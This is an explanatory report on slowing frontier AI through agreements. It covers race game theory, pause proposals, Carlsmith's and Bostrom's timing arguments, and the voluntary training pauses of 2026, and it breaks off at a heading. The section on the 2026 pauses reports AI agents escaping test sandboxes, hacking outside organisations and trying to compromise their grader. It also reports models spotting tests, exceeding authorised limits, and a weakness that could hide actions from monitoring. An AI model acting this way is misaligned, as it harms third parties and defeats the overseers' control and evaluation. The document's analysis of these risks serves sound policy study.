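# Whether frontier AI development can be slowed by agreement, and how ambition trades off against political feasibility

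## What a slowdown is and why it needs coordination

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed at which frontier AI becomes more capable. People who want one fear that developers will build systems that nobody can control, or that criminals and hostile states will misuse, before researchers learn how to make them safe. A slower pace would give researchers more time. By September 2026 top AI executives were saying that they wanted a slowdown too, and Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) listed the obstacles as competition, the reluctance of the US government and geopolitics. Competition and geopolitics both discourage slowing down alone, because a company or country that does so may achieve little except losing its place to a rival.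 This is why so many proposals involve some kind of agreement.

### How developers build frontier models

Developers first train a model, then run it each time someone asks it a question, which is called inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network huge amounts of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections when it makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

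Both activities consume compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion operations) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can try, and the major ones are in the United States and China, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* notes. The small number of developers is one reason to think an agreement is possible.

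The list may not stay short, because developers can "distil" a strong model by training a smaller one on its outputs. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it helps followers close a lead (the number of months by which a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger initial training runs. A rule that limits only the initial training run would therefore miss a growing share of progress.

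The speed of AI development has become a pressing concern because AI systems now do part of the work of building better AI systems. This process, called recursive self-improvement, may speed up progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees it emerging across the industry and thinks it could outpace efforts to keep systems safe, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

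Automated research could also put a company that slows down alone further behind its rivals. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, illustrates this with a one-month pause. Today, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all of the research, with thousands of copies running round the clock, the same pause might set the company back by several months of progress, and the gap would keep growing. Nobody knows whether full automation would have this effect, as 80,000 Hours concedes.

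### Slower pace, pause, halt and ceiling

A slowdown lets every developer keep working but limits how fast models improve. Governments could, for example, cap the compute used in any single training run and raise the cap gradually. 80,000 Hours sees capping compute as an imperfect way to limit capability, because engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and was reportedly trained with a fraction of the compute.

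A pause stops frontier training for a planned period or until a stated condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) proposed the best-known example, a six-month pause. A halt has no planned length and ends only when demanding conditions are met.

A capability ceiling limits how capable a model may be but lets work below that limit continue. Pachocki proposed something similar in November 2026, with companies committing not to cross shared limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but The Straits Times notes that he gave no starting figure or date.

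Proposals often mix these forms. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The prohibition would last until those conditions are met, as in a halt, but AI below superintelligence would stay legal, as under a ceiling.

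Existing models could stay in use under all four. 80,000 Hours points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as before. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) likewise ruled out a ban on AI research as a whole or on systems already on the market. A finished model can still become more useful as engineers give it more compute or better software tools, so a stop to training would sharply slow the growth of capability but not quite end it.

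### Why nobody wants to slow first

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models the basic difficulty as a game between two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. One of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The winner gets a large prize and the other country gets a smaller one. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces the payoff for both.

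In an example with invented numbers, two developers, X and Y, compete, and the winner gains 100 while the loser gains 20. At equal speed, each has an even chance of winning and an average result of 60. If either races, the added danger lowers both developers' results by 10. A developer that slows while the other races has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its average result is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 26, and the racer's is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10 = 74.

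| | Y slows | Y races |
|---|---|---|
| **X slows** | X gets 60, Y gets 60 | X gets 26, Y gets 74 |
| **X races** | X gets 74, Y gets 26 | X gets 50, Y gets 50 |

X and Y each get 60 if both slow and 50 if both race, so both prefer slowing together to racing together. But if Y slows, X can get 74 by racing instead of 60, and if Y races, X gets 50 by racing and 26 by slowing. X therefore does better by racing whatever Y does. The same is true for Y, so both race and get 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both sides understand the situation and neither means harm.

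Fairly good inspection would be enough to deter cheating, even without fines. Suppose inspectors catch a side racing in secret before it has gained any advantage, and the other side immediately starts racing too. The cheating side then gets 50 instead of 74. If the chance of such early detection is *d*, cheating is worth 74 − 24*d* on average, which is less than the 60 from complying once *d* exceeds about 58 per cent.

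A penalty directly lowers the payoff from racing. A fine of 40 with an even chance of detection reduces it by 20 on average, so racing alone yields 54 instead of 74, less than the 60 from keeping the agreement. That is enough to sustain an agreement if each developer already trusts the other to comply. But a developer that expects its rival to race would still race, because 50 − 20 = 30 is more than the 26 from slowing alone. Slowing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does only when the expected penalty exceeds 24, and a penalty that large gives each developer a reason to trust the other to comply.

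In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) doubt that states could make such commitments strong enough, because no realistic penalty outweighs national survival. They put their hopes in verification, which lets each party to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Verification doesn't change the underlying stakes, but it exposes cheating, so neither side can expect to gain from cheating for long.

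The developers' incentives change if the cost of the danger rises from 10 to 30. Racing alone is then worth 54, slowing together still 60, racing together 30, and slowing alone 6. Each developer now wants to slow if it is sure the other will too, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. This happens once the danger costs more than the extra prize money a lone racer can expect, which is 24 in this example. Above that point, an inspector's main job is to reassure each developer that the other is slowing.

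Now suppose Y believes the danger is imaginary. Y values racing together at 60, the same as slowing together, and racing alone at 84, so it gains nothing from a mutual slowdown. Inspection alone cannot deter Y from racing, because even if it is caught early, it still gets the 60 it would have had anyway. An expected penalty above 24 would deter it, but Y has no reason to agree to one. X, who puts the danger at 30, then gets 6 by slowing alone or 30 by racing, so Y's disbelief is enough to make X join a race it fears.

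A player who does not fear disaster may even prefer racing to mutual caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development has a higher payoff in every round, so two racers do better than two careful players if there is no final risk of disaster. The careful players do better only when the risk that racing can build up exceeds about 13 per cent.

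Whether a player will hold back from the race depends on how likely it thinks disaster is, and how bad disaster would be compared with winning. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule of thumb. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, a player will stay out of the race alongside a rival once it puts the probability of disaster above 50 per cent. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) instead fix the probability at 15 per cent and calculate how bad disaster must seem. By their formulas, if two states are equally matched, the prize is winner-takes-all and there is little technological uncertainty, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival once it rates disaster about 1.6 times as bad as a safe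 victory is good. To pause while the rival races, it would have to rate disaster nearly nine times as bad. Between those figures, whether a state pauses depends on whether it trusts its rival to pause too.

These models agree more than their titles suggest. Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the players believe about the danger and the prize, which the models can't settle. Each model also simplifies by treating a country as a single decision-maker and including only two players, whereas Roussel and colleagues expect more players to leave less room for a pause. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the policy under study.

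### The open letter of March 2023

The institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. A week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the total later passed 31,000. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If companies could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, subject to independent audit.

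No pause followed. The signatories had seen the coordination problem, which is why the letter asked for a pause that was "verifiable" and included "all key actors", but they had no inspectors and no penalties to offer. The Future of Life Institute believed that the companies might like a pause but felt unable to take one, like the two developers stuck at 50 when they could both have 60. It also acknowledged that the government measures in the letter would take longer than six months. Among the critics, Bill Gates did not think that asking one group to pause would solve anything, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the dangers of AI, thought six months was far too little.

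Roussel and colleagues see signs that governments take the danger more seriously than they did. They point to the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results, to the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month, and to the new AI safety institutes. That may be so, but none of these measures limited the speed of development, and a government can fund safety testing without falling behind a rival. In 2026, some companies briefly paused training on their own and more than 1,100 AI employees asked Washington for a way to slow down, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Even then, neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow AI by regulation.

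### Four questions and two kinds of feasibility

Proposals for a slowdown differ so much that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions:

- What does the proposal restrict?
- How much time would it gain?
- Who must agree to it?
- How would anyone check compliance?

The 2023 letter, for example, would have restricted training runs above the level of GPT-4, and the institute suggested a compute threshold as a practical way to set that limit. The time gained is harder to state than the length of the pause, because if companies spend six months buying chips and refining their methods, they will recover part of the lost progress as soon as training resumes. The pause needed agreement from a very small number of companies or, failing that, from their governments. The signatories asked for the pause to be verifiable but did not say how, which left open the possibility of a covert project, meaning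 secret AI development that breaks an agreement.

The answers affect a plan's ambition, its political feasibility and its technical feasibility. Ambition is how much the plan would reduce the danger if governments or companies adopted it and kept to it. Political feasibility is how likely those who must agree to the plan are to adopt it and keep to it. Technical feasibility is whether the parties could verify and enforce the plan once they had adopted it. Companies and governments rejected the 2023 pause before anyone had tried to verify one, so its failure is little evidence about technical feasibility. Conversely, two governments might sincerely want a treaty but have no way to detect a covert project.

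The two are still connected, because a government may refuse the inspection itself. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing a state's other military secrets. The conflict is worst when inspectors cannot tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out arms control for AI in general. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, since a project to build it should look different from ordinary civilian AI work and no economy yet depends on superintelligence.

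That hope assumes large, recognisable training sites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training spread over several data centres and distillation are making many AI projects less dependent on big centralised facilities. The less projects depend on such facilities, the more an inspector must see to be sure, and the harder it is to get a government's consent to the inspection.

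## The argument that the best outcomes need the most cooperation

Many advocates of a slowdown believe that the safest outcomes depend on the widest cooperation, which is the hardest kind to get. They reason that making advanced AI safe takes time, that a developer can gain much time only if its rivals slow down too, and that agreement gets harder as more rivals have to join. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a version of this argument, with many reservations, in his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

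The time is mainly for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Failure could lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and people lose power over the future. Carlsmith reasons that if developers lack the time at each stage to make the next generation of systems safe, they will eventually build an unsafe one. AI systems may do most of the alignment research, and much faster than people could, but they will still need some time.

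A developer that acts alone can either burn a lead, which means using its advantage over rivals to do safety work while staying in front, or drop out of the race. Burning a lead gains no more time than the lead itself. If a company drops out, the developers that stay in still pose the danger, although the company can still do safety research and give it away.

Within one country, a government can make every company slow down at once, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this. He would bar companies from taking a dangerous next step until a neutral body had approved their safety case, a detailed argument that the system is safe. Regulators already require this for nuclear power and commercial flight. But no comparable authority exists above governments, so foreign developers could carry on, and the fear that they will also complicates the case for domestic rules.

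### Greenblatt's ranking of plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) ranks plans by how much political will they require. Each plan suits a different situation, from strong international cooperation down to almost no interest in the problem.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in AI capability |
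| **B** | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years for focused safety work |
| **C** | A leading AI company | The company's own lead of 2 to 9 months |
| **D** | A small team inside an unwilling company | A limited share of the company's compute |
| **E** | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Under Plan C, the company uses its few months to reach a "handoff", even a makeshift one, in which people entrust the work to AI systems. Under Plan D, the team tries to get useful research out of the company's AI and to prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E, there is so little to work with that the main task is to build political will. An agreement on the scale of the AI 2040 plan for the United States and China would be near the top of the table.

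Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody can test them against past cases. Plan A also has far more investment in safety than Plan E, as well as more time. A company that spent heavily on safety without slowing down might get some of the benefit, so restraint on rivals can't be credited with the whole difference of 68 percentage points. Greenblatt would put most effort into Plans C and D.

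The benefit of a slowdown may not grow in proportion to its length. Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research. If he is right, Plan B, which provides one to three years compared with Plan A's ten, would deliver more than a proportional share of Plan A's benefit.

He also doubts that an agreement could hold for decades, citing an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a covert project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, because experiments also need compute, or it might speed up because of automated research. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems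 for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer.

### Two standards for difficulty

Many people dismiss plans like A as unrealistic because they need international cooperation. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that such people did not hold technical work to the same standard. As she told it, people who feared extinction had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence. When that proved too hard, they still refused to consider slowing AI down, because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, though her first guess was "probably", and she wanted people to think properly before rejecting the idea.

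She also pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. These cases weaken the claim that a profitable technology will inevitably arrive on schedule. They offer less reassurance that rival countries would hold back, since none of these technologies promised one country a quick military advantage over another. The vaccine ban also shows that holding back a technology can lead to deaths.

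Carlsmith gives a reason for treating the two kinds of ambition differently. AI may soon do a large share of alignment research, but extra AI labour may not help much with reaching an agreement, which depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. He still thinks people dismiss international restraint too quickly, because they judge it by today's politics and political will could change drastically as AI transforms daily life. For example, the Allies in the Second World War mobilised 60 to 80 million personnel once they recognised the threat.

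Grace also questions whether a developer has to restrain its rivals to make a difference. In one of her models, two players divide their effort between safety and speed, and an AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. A player that puts everything into safety has no chance of winning, but its racing rival can use half of the resulting research. If both players race, the danger is 7 per cent whoever wins. If one is careful, the rival gets halfway to full safety, which cuts the danger to about 3.5 per cent. The careful player therefore does better by slowing down alone, even though the rival wins and might use its victory less wisely. Grace thinks her models "probably aren't very good", and the result depends on the rival using the research.

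The difficulty of agreement depends partly on expectations, because in a coordination game each side slows down only if it expects the other to. Carlsmith therefore warns that a government that assumes an agreement is impossible may help to make it so. In his example, each country trusts itself to be more careful than its rival. It puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Each therefore has a safety reason to race if its rival is already rushing, though both would be far safer if neither did.

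### If the danger is small

Someone who expects ordinary engineering to fix safety problems as they appear will reject the first premise, because there would be little left to fix with extra time. Greenblatt's 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover is far from a consensus, and it applies only if almost nobody tries to prevent one. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, though this is a different measure because people might survive a takeover. But a person who starts from 5 per cent and expects AI to cure diseases and create great wealth has good reason to question what a decade of delay would achieve.

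Carlsmith sets this objection aside because his essay assumes that loss of control is worth taking seriously, but he asks the people who raise it what they would want if they changed their minds. His own priority is to "build the brakes", so that governments and companies can slow down if the evidence becomes more worrying. Preparing to slow down requires giving up less than slowing down does, so a fairly small danger could justify it. He also criticises advocates who would accept almost any delay even if the risk were 1 per cent or less, or who demand something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes. Delay has its own dangers, so the case for it depends on the pace of safety research as well as the size of the risk.

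### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience, makes the fullest recent case against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

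Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, the life expectancy they would have if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching now gives more expected years of life than never launching when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

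The calculation depends on how much life a success would add. It also leaves out the option of waiting for safety research to lower the risk, so Bostrom works out how long a delay would maximise life expectancy:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the probability that launching today would kill everyone, and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and *m*₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Roughly speaking, it is worth waiting another year as long as the extra safety work saves more lives than people lose by dying in the meantime. The formula gives these delays:

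| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 20% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | No delay | No delay | 8 months |
| **20%** | No delay | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |
| **50%** | No delay | 7.3 years | 1.7 years |
| **90%** | 26 years | 9.9 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research advances at a moderate or slow pace. Very fast research soon finishes the work, while very slow research usually achieves too little to make up for the deaths that occur during the wait. Bostrom gets somewhat longer delays when he gives less weight to distant years of life, and shorter ones when he assumes that superintelligence would also make life much better. Old, ill and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving priority to the worst off would mean launching even earlier.

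The objection is to the claim that more time is always better, not to the premises about rivals. Carlsmith accepts the basic trade-off but thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 per cent. Bostrom gets his figure by spreading everyone's deaths evenly over time, with an average of 40 years left. With 0.75 per cent in the formula, a 20 per cent risk that shrinks by a fifth each year justifies a delay of 8.6 years, up from 3.2, and a 5 per cent risk justifies 2.4 years, up from none. The lower rate fits short delays better than long ones, because people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age.

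Counting future generations makes a bigger difference. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he originally planned to analyse how to minimise the risk of extinction, but left it for later work that he may never do. Carlsmith regards ignoring future people as a glaring moral omission. For humanity as a whole, the danger of waiting is that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation first. He puts the chance of this at about 0.1 per cent a year. If superintelligence would remove that danger completely, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years, even for an initial risk of 5 per cent that shrinks by a fifth each year. That is close to the length of Plan A, though the calculation generously assumes that safety research keeps up the same pace throughout.

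Even on this view, waiting for near-certainty of safety would be a mistake. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. A government that mainly serves its living citizens may therefore want to stop waiting well before it would be best for future generations.

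### Power in the hands of the enforcers

An opponent could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because the power needed to enforce a wide agreement might be dangerous too. This is Carlsmith's most serious doubt. A national regulator can approve a technology without controlling it, just as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any. This is much harder between rival countries, because an international body would need to see how a new model works before approving it, and the country that built the model would fear its secrets leaking to its rivals, or even to their covert projects.

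Governments could avoid the problem by sharing all their secrets, but the leading country would lose its lead. They could also merge their work into a single project, or one country could use military dominance to impose limits on the rest. Carlsmith worries that a single project or a dominant country would hold too much power, and that a democracy which gave up its lead might help an authoritarian rival gain lasting supremacy. Detecting secret research on algorithms would take far more intrusive surveillance than monitoring data centres.

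Bostrom compares three kinds of pause that roughly match Greenblatt's Plans C, B and A. He finds a pause by a leading company relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement powers and ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium could last longer, but an exemption for national security might push AI work into the armed forces, where there is less democratic oversight. A global ban could gain the most time, and it could avoid that exemption if it covered every new frontier system. But it would leave nowhere for development to continue, so he sees a greater risk that it becomes permanent or leads to a global totalitarian system.

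Carlsmith replies that an unrestrained race can also concentrate power in whichever company or government wins it. A slowdown would give societies time to build checks on that power. Governments that doubt the danger of takeover might even join an agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. He suggests dividing oversight between several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. These safeguards reduce the danger of concentrated power but don't remove it, and he is particularly wary of plans that depend on one country or coalition, even a democratic one, dominating the others. How much Plan A would improve the outcome therefore depends on whether governments join it willingly and can end it.

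### Research on the newest models

Safety researchers may learn little about dangerous systems until those systems exist. This challenges the first premise, or at least the assumption that a year gained now is worth as much as a year gained later. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have an AI capable enough to matter, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress and several years at the ordinary pace, before progress becomes very slow. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have such a system and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

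A pause that comes too early could do lasting harm, because people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another one when it mattered. Bostrom also warns that the catch-up once training resumes, known as an overhang, could make capability leap suddenly and leave society no chance to get used to the systems in between.

This changes when a slowdown should happen more than whether it should. Somebody still has to stop at the critical moment. Bostrom notes that it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months. If American and Chinese projects reached that point together, neither would have much of a lead to use for a pause. He suggests that both countries could then temporarily suspend large training runs, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. Moving fast now may therefore still end in an agreement between rivals, though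 a much shorter one than Plan A.

Carlsmith wants a slowdown that allows alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. He would slow development repeatedly, requiring developers to meet a safety standard before each new stage. This reduces the conflict between slowing down and learning from the newest models, but inspectors would have to distinguish permitted research from forbidden progress.

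The two philosophers draw different conclusions from the danger that AI will make biological weapons easier to build. Carlsmith thinks that if anyone is going to pause, this danger is a reason to do it earlier, because the systems in circulation during the pause would be less dangerous. Bostrom thinks it is a reason to keep a late pause short. Either way, somebody must judge when a system is safe enough for development to continue, and better tests may only partly settle that. In Bostrom's model, tests easily expose a system that is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, but they usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

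## Voluntary restraint by AI companies

Voluntary restraint is the least demanding kind of slowdown, because a company can begin it without a law or a rival's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried it in 2026, pausing some of their training, holding back new models and promising to let outside evaluators watch them work, while competing with each other and with Google.

### The pauses of 2026

The first pauses followed an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well autonomous AI agents could exploit software flaws. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped from the closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading their work.

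OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results, on models it was preparing for release. It announced this as a two-week pause on 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own post *Path to Astra* (2026).

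On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had found to be extremely good at hacking. 80,000 Hours says that safety testers had told the company they could not determine whether Astra was safe. The model could recognise that it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence that it was safe. A pause before the release gave OpenAI time to tighten its security, but the company did not wait until the testers' doubts were resolved.

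In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during evaluations (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the pause applied only to the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

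OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

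Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

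Three days before training resumed, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving a product doesn't stop a company from training its successor. KTVU's timeline of 30 November lists the halted rollout but no later release.

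On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

| Company and date | What it stopped | How long | Has it ended? |
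|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning on models due for release | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Yes |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | Reported as temporary |
| **OpenAI, September** | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
| **OpenAI, 28 September** | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No stated end | No release listed by 30 November |
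| **Anthropic, November** | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | No, due to end in January |

### How much time the pauses gained

These pauses lasted days or weeks, and competitors kept working. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also kept selling new models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more on 9 November.

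Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. That comparison is a fair measure of what Anthropic is risking, but the delay slows the frontier only modestly. WSOC-TV reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks and still make nearly 1.8 times the previous year's progress, and it is delaying only one stage of work on one model.

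The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the more basic problem that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. The company chose the original date and will decide when the safety work is good enough. The best evidence for the delay is Anthropic's 26 October filing ahead of its public share sale, which mentioned a postponement of "more than a month". A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so even this sceptical author believes that Anthropic postponed something. In the filing, Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

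Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, polled an audience of about 100 people by show of hands, some 40 per cent of them from frontier AI companies. He asked how many months ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop more safely. The typical answer, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, was a lead of about three months, of which the company would give up a third. That leaves about one month for safety work, less than the two to nine months in Greenblatt's Plan C.

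A show of hands is weak evidence, especially when people can see how their neighbours vote. The audience may have been too pessimistic, since Anthropic's six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei claimed a larger sacrifice in October, writing that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Kokotajlo asked about the moment of full automation, when a month's delay could hurt a company far more than it does now.

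### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies' policies leave them room to do less. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* adds that OpenAI would not rule out releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a comparable one. OpenAI's earlier policy had barred the release of anything above medium risk.

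In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safeguards to its models' capabilities, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, Anthropic may seldom have such a lead.

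Such clauses have a reasonable defence. In the example of the two developers, X gets 26 by slowing alone and 50 by racing, and its restraint doesn't stop Y from building something dangerous. A company that announces it will match its rivals is refusing to make that sacrifice alone. But one careless developer can then lead the others to loosen their safeguards, and each company judges for itself whether a rival has been careless. The clauses allow a company to loosen its safeguards but don't require it to, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in 2026 while rivals carried on.

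Financial pressures can work both for and against restraint. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, and its investors expect growth. Its share price rose almost 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with his essay. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

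### Amodei's three steps

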